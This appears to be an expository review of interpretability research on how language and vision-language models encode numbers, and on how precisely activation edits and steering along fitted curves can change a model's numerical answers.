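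Che and colleagues attribute the errors to a count that is already imprecise before the model chooses a number word. In two-dimensional plots, the hidden states for one to four dots formed separate clusters, while those for larger numbers overlapped. The plots are only suggestive, because they were made with t-SNE, which doesn't preserve distances. But the researchers also raised accuracy on realistic images by 2.5 percentage points by sharpening the attention of the heads that transfer and combine the count, so these heads seem to limit accuracy. The probes in *Numerosity VLM* likewise pointed to the later layers of the language part.

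Neither explanation covers every model. In *Getting to the Point*, Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to list the coordinates of each object in an image and then give the total. The training images had one to nine objects, and the test images had 10 to 18. The table compares the models' totals with the number of coordinates they listed.

| Model | Stated total correct | Number of coordinates correct |
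|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 19% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46% | 95% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 72% | 92% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 97% | 98% |

The Qwen models often listed the right number of objects and then gave the wrong total, as Pang and colleagues' explanation predicts. InternVL3.5 hardly ever made this mistake, although its training also stopped at nine. Alghisi and colleagues tested a newer model, Gemma 4 E4B, without fine-tuning. It gave the right total 22 per cent of the time when it answered directly, and it listed the right number of coordinates only 16 per cent of the time, so finding the objects seems to be part of that model's problem.

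### Telling the explanations apart

These gaps were found mostly in small models, and the largest model whose internals any of these studies examined was Qwen3-VL-32B. Yuchi and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which answered 94 per cent of their mixed-notation questions correctly. This particular gap may therefore be small in stronger models, but we can't tell from their answers alone which code they use.

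Where a gap exists, the information may appear too late for the network to use it. In Yuchi and colleagues' experiments, the best probes for scientific notation were near the top of the network, so few layers remained to use the information. Models with more accurate probes in their first three layers also gave more accurate answers, though this is a correlation across only seven models. The patching results also fit this explanation well.

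Another possibility, which Cacioli accepts, is that late layers read magnitude non-linearly or from several subspaces, which a single direction wouldn't capture. In GPT-J, for example, the circles of the helix mattered much more for addition than the line did, so shifting activations along a magnitude direction would leave most of what the model uses unchanged.

The code may also be a by-product that the network doesn't use for the task being tested. Cacioli suggests that logarithmic spacing in late layers may help a model predict text without helping it compare numbers.

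Four interventions could distinguish between these explanations. Each would change the hidden state of one number in a comparison, at a layer where a probe decodes its magnitude accurately. The first three replace all or part of that hidden state with the matching part from a run on a different number. The fourth copies the number's own hidden state into an earlier layer. The table gives the expected effect of each intervention on the answer.

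| Intervention | If the code arrives too late | If later layers read it in another form | If it is a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole hidden state | No change | Changes to fit the new number | May change, because other codes change too |
| Replace only the part along the probe's direction | No change | Little change | No change |
| Replace only the position on a curve fitted to magnitude | No change | Changes to fit the new number | No change |
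| Copy the hidden state into an earlier layer | More answers are correct | No clear gain | No gain |

The first three need a model that usually answers correctly, such as one of Yuchi and colleagues' fine-tuned models, because a change in a guess means little. The fourth needs a model that often fails. Che and colleagues note that large models contain redundant backup heads, which could hide the effect much as compensation does in monkeys, so researchers would also have to replace every copy of the number at once. They should also repeat the interventions on a comparison of similar difficulty that doesn't involve number, such as which of two words comes first in the alphabet, to serve the same purpose as the monkeys' colour task.

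## How reliably an edited number changes the output

If editing a code changes a network's answer at all, that can show the network uses the code. Controlling a number is harder because the answer has to change to the number the researcher chose. In Llama 2, for example, pushing activations along the birth-year directions mostly moved dates the right way, but by unpredictable amounts. One likely reason is that the same push has different effects under different codes.

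### What one push does under each code

Suppose a researcher finds the vector that turns the hidden state for 50 into the one for 60, then adds it to the hidden states for other numbers.

On an evenly spaced line, the vector that moves 50 to 60 adds 10 to any number. On a logarithmic line, it multiplies any number by 1.2, because adding log 60 − log 50, or log 1.2, to log n gives log(1.2n).

In a digit-wise code, 50 and 60 differ only on the tens circle, where the vector from digit 5 to digit 6 is (0.19, −0.59). The tens digit of 20 is at (0.31, 0.95). Adding the vector moves it to (0.50, 0.36), which is at the angle for digit 1, so the edit that changes 50 to 60 also changes 20 to 10.

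In a place code, the vector raises the activity of units that prefer numbers a little above 60 and lowers that of units that prefer numbers a little below 50. It hardly affects the units active for 20 or 500. The table assumes the same tuning width as the first comparison of the codes.

| Code | 20 becomes | 500 becomes | Expected mistakes when the edit is imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30 | 510 | Off by a similar amount at every size |
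| Log-compressed | 24 | 600 | Off by a similar percentage at every size |
| Digit-wise | 10 | 590 | One digit wrong, the others intact |
| Place code | 20 | 500 | No change, or a jump to a distant number |

The size of the push matters too. On a digit circle, a small push leaves the output digit unchanged because the nearest digit stays the same. Pushing by more than 3.24 times the circle's radius towards one digit moves all ten digits to within 18 degrees of it, so the push replaces any starting digit with that one instead of shifting it.

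If a hidden state encodes a number in several ways, editing one code leaves the others at the old number. In the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J, changing only the period-10 circle from 37 to 38 would leave the period-2 circle at "odd". Later layers would receive conflicting information, and the answer would depend on how much weight they give each part.

### How precise a magnitude edit can be

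If a researcher sets a magnitude probe's reading to a target value, the probe's error carries over to the edit. Yuchi and colleagues report median errors of 2.3 per cent on artificial questions and 19 per cent on scientific papers. For a target of 500, those errors are about 12 and 95 respectively.

The table shows how often each digit would be right for targets from 500 to 599. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with the medians at 500, and that the model reads magnitude just as the probe does.

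| Median error | Whole number | Hundreds digit | Tens digit | Units digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (2.3%) | 2% | 86% | 23% | 10% |
| 95 (19%) | 0.3% | 27% | 10% | 10% |

In both cases, the units digit would be right only as often as a random guess. Even with the smaller percentage error, the median error is less than half a unit only for numbers up to about 21. A magnitude edit might be precise enough to change which of two prices is higher, but it can't reliably turn 375 into 376.

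A researcher who knows the original number can do somewhat better by shifting the hidden state by the difference between the logarithms of the original and target numbers. If the probe reads 3 per cent too high both before and after the edit, the error cancels. This requires the error to stay constant throughout the shift, which is more plausible for a small change than a large one.

### Flipping one digit

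Levy and Geva avoided this limit by editing one digit at a time. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" for every number from 0 to 999 and edited the number's hidden state at layer 3. To add or subtract 5 from a digit, they reversed the sign of the hidden state's component along the two directions of that digit's circle.

An edit counted as exact if the chosen digit changed by 5 and the others stayed the same. The researchers also counted "close" answers, which in their example include those where the edited digit is off by one. That means within 100 of the target for the hundreds digit, within 10 for the tens and within 1 for the units. The last column gives the share of random numbers from 0 to 999 that would count as close.

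| Edited digit | Exact | Close | Close by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 19% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

Edits to the hundreds digit and the units digit produced close answers at nearly equal rates, but the units-digit result is much more impressive. Edits to the hundreds digit were close only two and a half times as often as chance. Half the edits to the units digit came within 1 of the target, which a magnitude edit with an error of 12 could not do.

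When Levy and Geva instead edited the number along a linear probe's direction, less than 1 per cent of the answers were exact, in line with the error budget above. The comparison may favour the circular edit, because they multiplied the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, and they describe no similar search for the linear edit.

They chose such a large factor so that the edit might outweigh any other copies of the number in the hidden state. Most edits still failed to produce the intended number, so other copies may remain, or some information may have reached the end of the prompt before layer 3. Baeumel and colleagues' neuron swaps produced the exact number more often in the same model, but they replaced the activity of many neurons in the middle and later layers with activity the model had itself produced.

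### Editing an answer the model has already computed

The highest hit rates come from editing the answer late in the network. Juan and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99, either as text or as an image of the written problem. They made their edits at layer 43 of 48, on the last token before the answer, and used only problems the model solved correctly in both forms.

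Researchers trained a set of 22 directions for each combination of format and operation. The goal was to make the model give another problem's answer when they replaced a hidden state's position along these directions with the position from that other problem. After the replacement, the model wrote the whole intended answer 69 to 86 per cent of the time.

Gemma writes one digit at a time, so an edit can change the first digit without changing the rest of the number to match. Juan and colleagues divided the 22 directions into nine that the output layer uses to choose the next digit and 13 that it can't use. Editing only the nine gave the new first digit a probability of 95 per cent. In a separate test with the first digit supplied, editing the nine gave the intended second digit a probability of only 13 per cent.

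The other 13 directions carry the rest of the answer. In one test, the nine directions came from a problem whose answer was, for example, 52, and the 13 came from a problem whose answer was 57. The model usually wrote 5 and then 7. Across such pairs, it gave the number from the 13 directions 69 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when those directions came from an unrelated number. Scoring only the first digit would therefore miss most of the failures.

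*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) examines which number Qwen3 4B picks when any number would do. On one prompt, the model picked 17. Changing a single MLP value in layer 35 made it pick 24, and changing one in layer 28 made it pick 27. One of these changes was more than twice as large as the MLP's whole normal output, so changing a single value can be a large edit.

Edits may also fail on inputs in a different format from the one they were trained on. When Juan and colleagues used directions trained on text to edit problems shown as images, they recovered 33 per cent of the effect of directions trained on images. Directions trained on images recovered 58 per cent of the effect when used on text. When the operation was the same in both formats, recovery averaged 53 per cent, rising to 91 per cent after they rotated and rescaled the edits to fit the new format. The format changes where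 the model represents the numbers more than how they are arranged relative to each other.

### Steering along a curve

A straight push has another problem if the hidden states for successive numbers lie on a curve. Suppose the numbers from 10 to 90 are evenly spaced around a half circle, with 10 at one end and 90 at the other. The straight path between them runs through the centre, which is equally far from every number. The nearest number is 10 until the centre and 90 after it, so a model that gave the nearest number would jump straight from 10 to 90, however small the steps. On a shallower arc, the nearest number would change in order, but the hidden state would still leave the curve.

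Wurgaft and colleagues found such jumps in Llama 3.1 8B and avoided them by steering along a fitted curve. In their ages task, the model had to say how old Bob is, given that he is a certain number of years older than Alice, with answers from 10 to 100. They reduced the hidden states at layer 28 to 64 principal components and averaged them for each answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined segments, through the 91 averages in numerical order.

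Distance along this curve tracked the distance between the model's outputs almost perfectly. To test steering, the researchers moved the hidden state from one age's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step they compared the model's answer probabilities with the nearest ones on a second curve, fitted to its unedited outputs. Their results correspond to a typical overlap of about 0.90 for steering along the hidden-state curve and 0.76 for steering in a straight line, where 1 means identical.

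The straight-line edit also replaced the entire hidden state, while the curved edit changed only the 64 components and left the rest of the prompt's hidden state intact. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and limited both edits to the same 64 components. The two edits then produced about equally natural outputs. On ages, the straight line scored 0.188 and the curve 0.208, where lower is better.

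The curve still took the model through 95 per cent of the ages between the start and the target. But an age was the model's most likely next token at only 48 per cent of the points along the curve, so the 95 per cent figure probably comes from comparing ages only with one another, not with all possible tokens.

The end of the path matters more than the route for setting a number. In Oozeer and colleagues' comparison, both paths end at the same average hidden state, so both gave the target age the same probability. The target was always the most likely answer, but its probability was only 14 per cent. Their own method, which learns a path from the model's outputs and replaces the whole hidden state, gave the target a probability of 79 per cent but passed through only 14 per cent of the ages in between. They attribute the stronger effect partly to replacing the whole state.

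A curve is therefore most useful for reaching values the researcher hasn't measured. The ages task doesn't test this, because the spline passes through the average for every age. Researchers could test it by fitting the curve to even ages only and trying to steer the model to odd ones.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for hidden states that would produce a smooth sequence of output probabilities. The search began from a straight line, but the resulting paths followed the fitted curve better than a straight line did, which suggests that the curve isn't just a product of the fitting method. The support is weaker for ages than for weekdays. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the paths scored 0.47 for ages and 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.24 and 0.42 for a straight line.

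### When an edit changes more than the number

*The Shape of Beliefs* tests steering on a quantity that the prompt never states, the mean of a distribution. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. The researchers computed one average of the last-layer hidden states for lists with a mean of 300 and another for lists with a mean of 700, then moved hidden states from the first average towards the second.

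Steering along a straight line moved the mean to about 500 as intended but spread the predictions too widely, whereas steering along a fitted curve kept the standard deviation near 100. A third method, which steered with a series of gradually changing probe directions, preserved the spread only between about 300 and 500. This may be partly because each direction works only locally. A probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 became less accurate on pairs of higher means.

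Someone who checked only the mean would have judged the straight-line edit a success. For a single number, the equivalent mistake is to check which answer is most likely but not how probable it is.

Steering along a curve probably helps more when the hidden states curve more strongly. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, found that the advantage of curved steering grew with curvature on artificial surfaces. Their tests on language models concerned behavioural traits such as power-seeking, so they provide little evidence about ordered quantities.

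### Known tasks and unused pathways

Oozeer and colleagues object that Wurgaft and colleagues' method requires too much advance knowledge. The researcher has to label the hidden states, order the labels and decide whether the curve closes into a loop. This is a minor problem for numbers, because their order is already known. It is less clear whether a curve fitted to one question about ages would work in a news article or for prices. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple, template-based text and looked only at the next token.

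A more serious objection to any edit along selected directions is that it can produce the intended answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use for the task, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

A two-value hidden state shows how this can happen. The first value holds the number, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use only the second value, which is always 0 for these inputs. The hidden state is then (3, 0) for 3 and (7, 0) for 7, so replacing the whole hidden state for 3 with the one for 7 doesn't change the output.

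Now suppose the researcher replaces only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The two hidden states differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the edit adds (2, 2) and produces (5, 2). The output can change because the second value is no longer 0. The edit works only because it combines a value the model doesn't read with one that is normally inactive, even though the result makes the diagonal seem to carry the number the model uses.

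Makelov and colleagues found this effect in a real model, on a task that involved tracking names in a sentence. They used the same kind of training that Juan and colleagues later used to find their 22 directions. The resulting direction, among the neurons of an MLP layer, seemed to encode a name's position, even though that layer contributed almost nothing to the task.

They don't reject such edits altogether. In the same task, they found a direction in the main hidden state that passed further checks on how the model used it. They argue that edits there are less prone to the illusion than edits to the neurons inside an MLP, because many patterns of activity in those neurons have no effect on the MLP's output. Juan and colleagues, Wurgaft and colleagues, and Levy and Geva all edited the main hidden state.

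Juan and colleagues also examined the pathway directly by comparing the effect of swapping the 13 directions with the natural difference between two unedited runs, at the step where the model writes the second digit. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.11 at layer 44, rose to 0.72 at layer 45, and had a median of 0.85 in the last layer. The edit therefore eventually changed the network much as a different number would.

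The digit flips are more open to doubt, because multiplying part of a hidden state by 19 takes it far outside its normal range. The warning sign in the two-value example is also a value that the model never produces on its own. Steering along a curve fitted to natural hidden states reduces the risk of leaving the normal range.

### What an editing study should report

Researchers should first report how often the model gives exactly the intended number, with every digit correct. They should also give the chance rate for the same measure, since an answer can be "close" 19 per cent of the time by luck. Finally, they should state whether they edited an input or an answer the model had already computed, and at which layer, because an edit can come too late to have any effect.

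Researchers should report the size of an edit's misses by digit and by the size of the number, as they would for a probe. An edit that is exact 10 per cent of the time and otherwise off by one in the chosen digit gives much more control than one whose misses are scattered.

Researchers need a separate test for an edit's side effects. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) applies each edit to questions the model had answered correctly about a third concept. The most effective method made 21 per cent of those answers wrong in Llama 3.1 8B. A study of numbers could check whether editing the first number in a sum also changes the second, and whether the model still correctly answers questions about other numbers in the same passage.

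The study should also report the dose response, or how the answer changes as the edit gets stronger. Along either kind of number line, the answer should change steadily, but on a digit circle it should stay the same and then jump. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) edit hidden states towards chosen values of a different graded property, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another. The same approach would let researchers plot the model's answer against the intended number and see where the edits stop controlling it.

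Finally, each edit needs to be compared with pushes of the same length in random directions. Directions chosen at random from thousands of dimensions may be too weak a control, because hidden states hardly vary along most of them. Juan and colleagues therefore drew their random directions from the principal components of the model's hidden states. If an edit needs a large multiplier, as the digit flips did, the control should use the same one.
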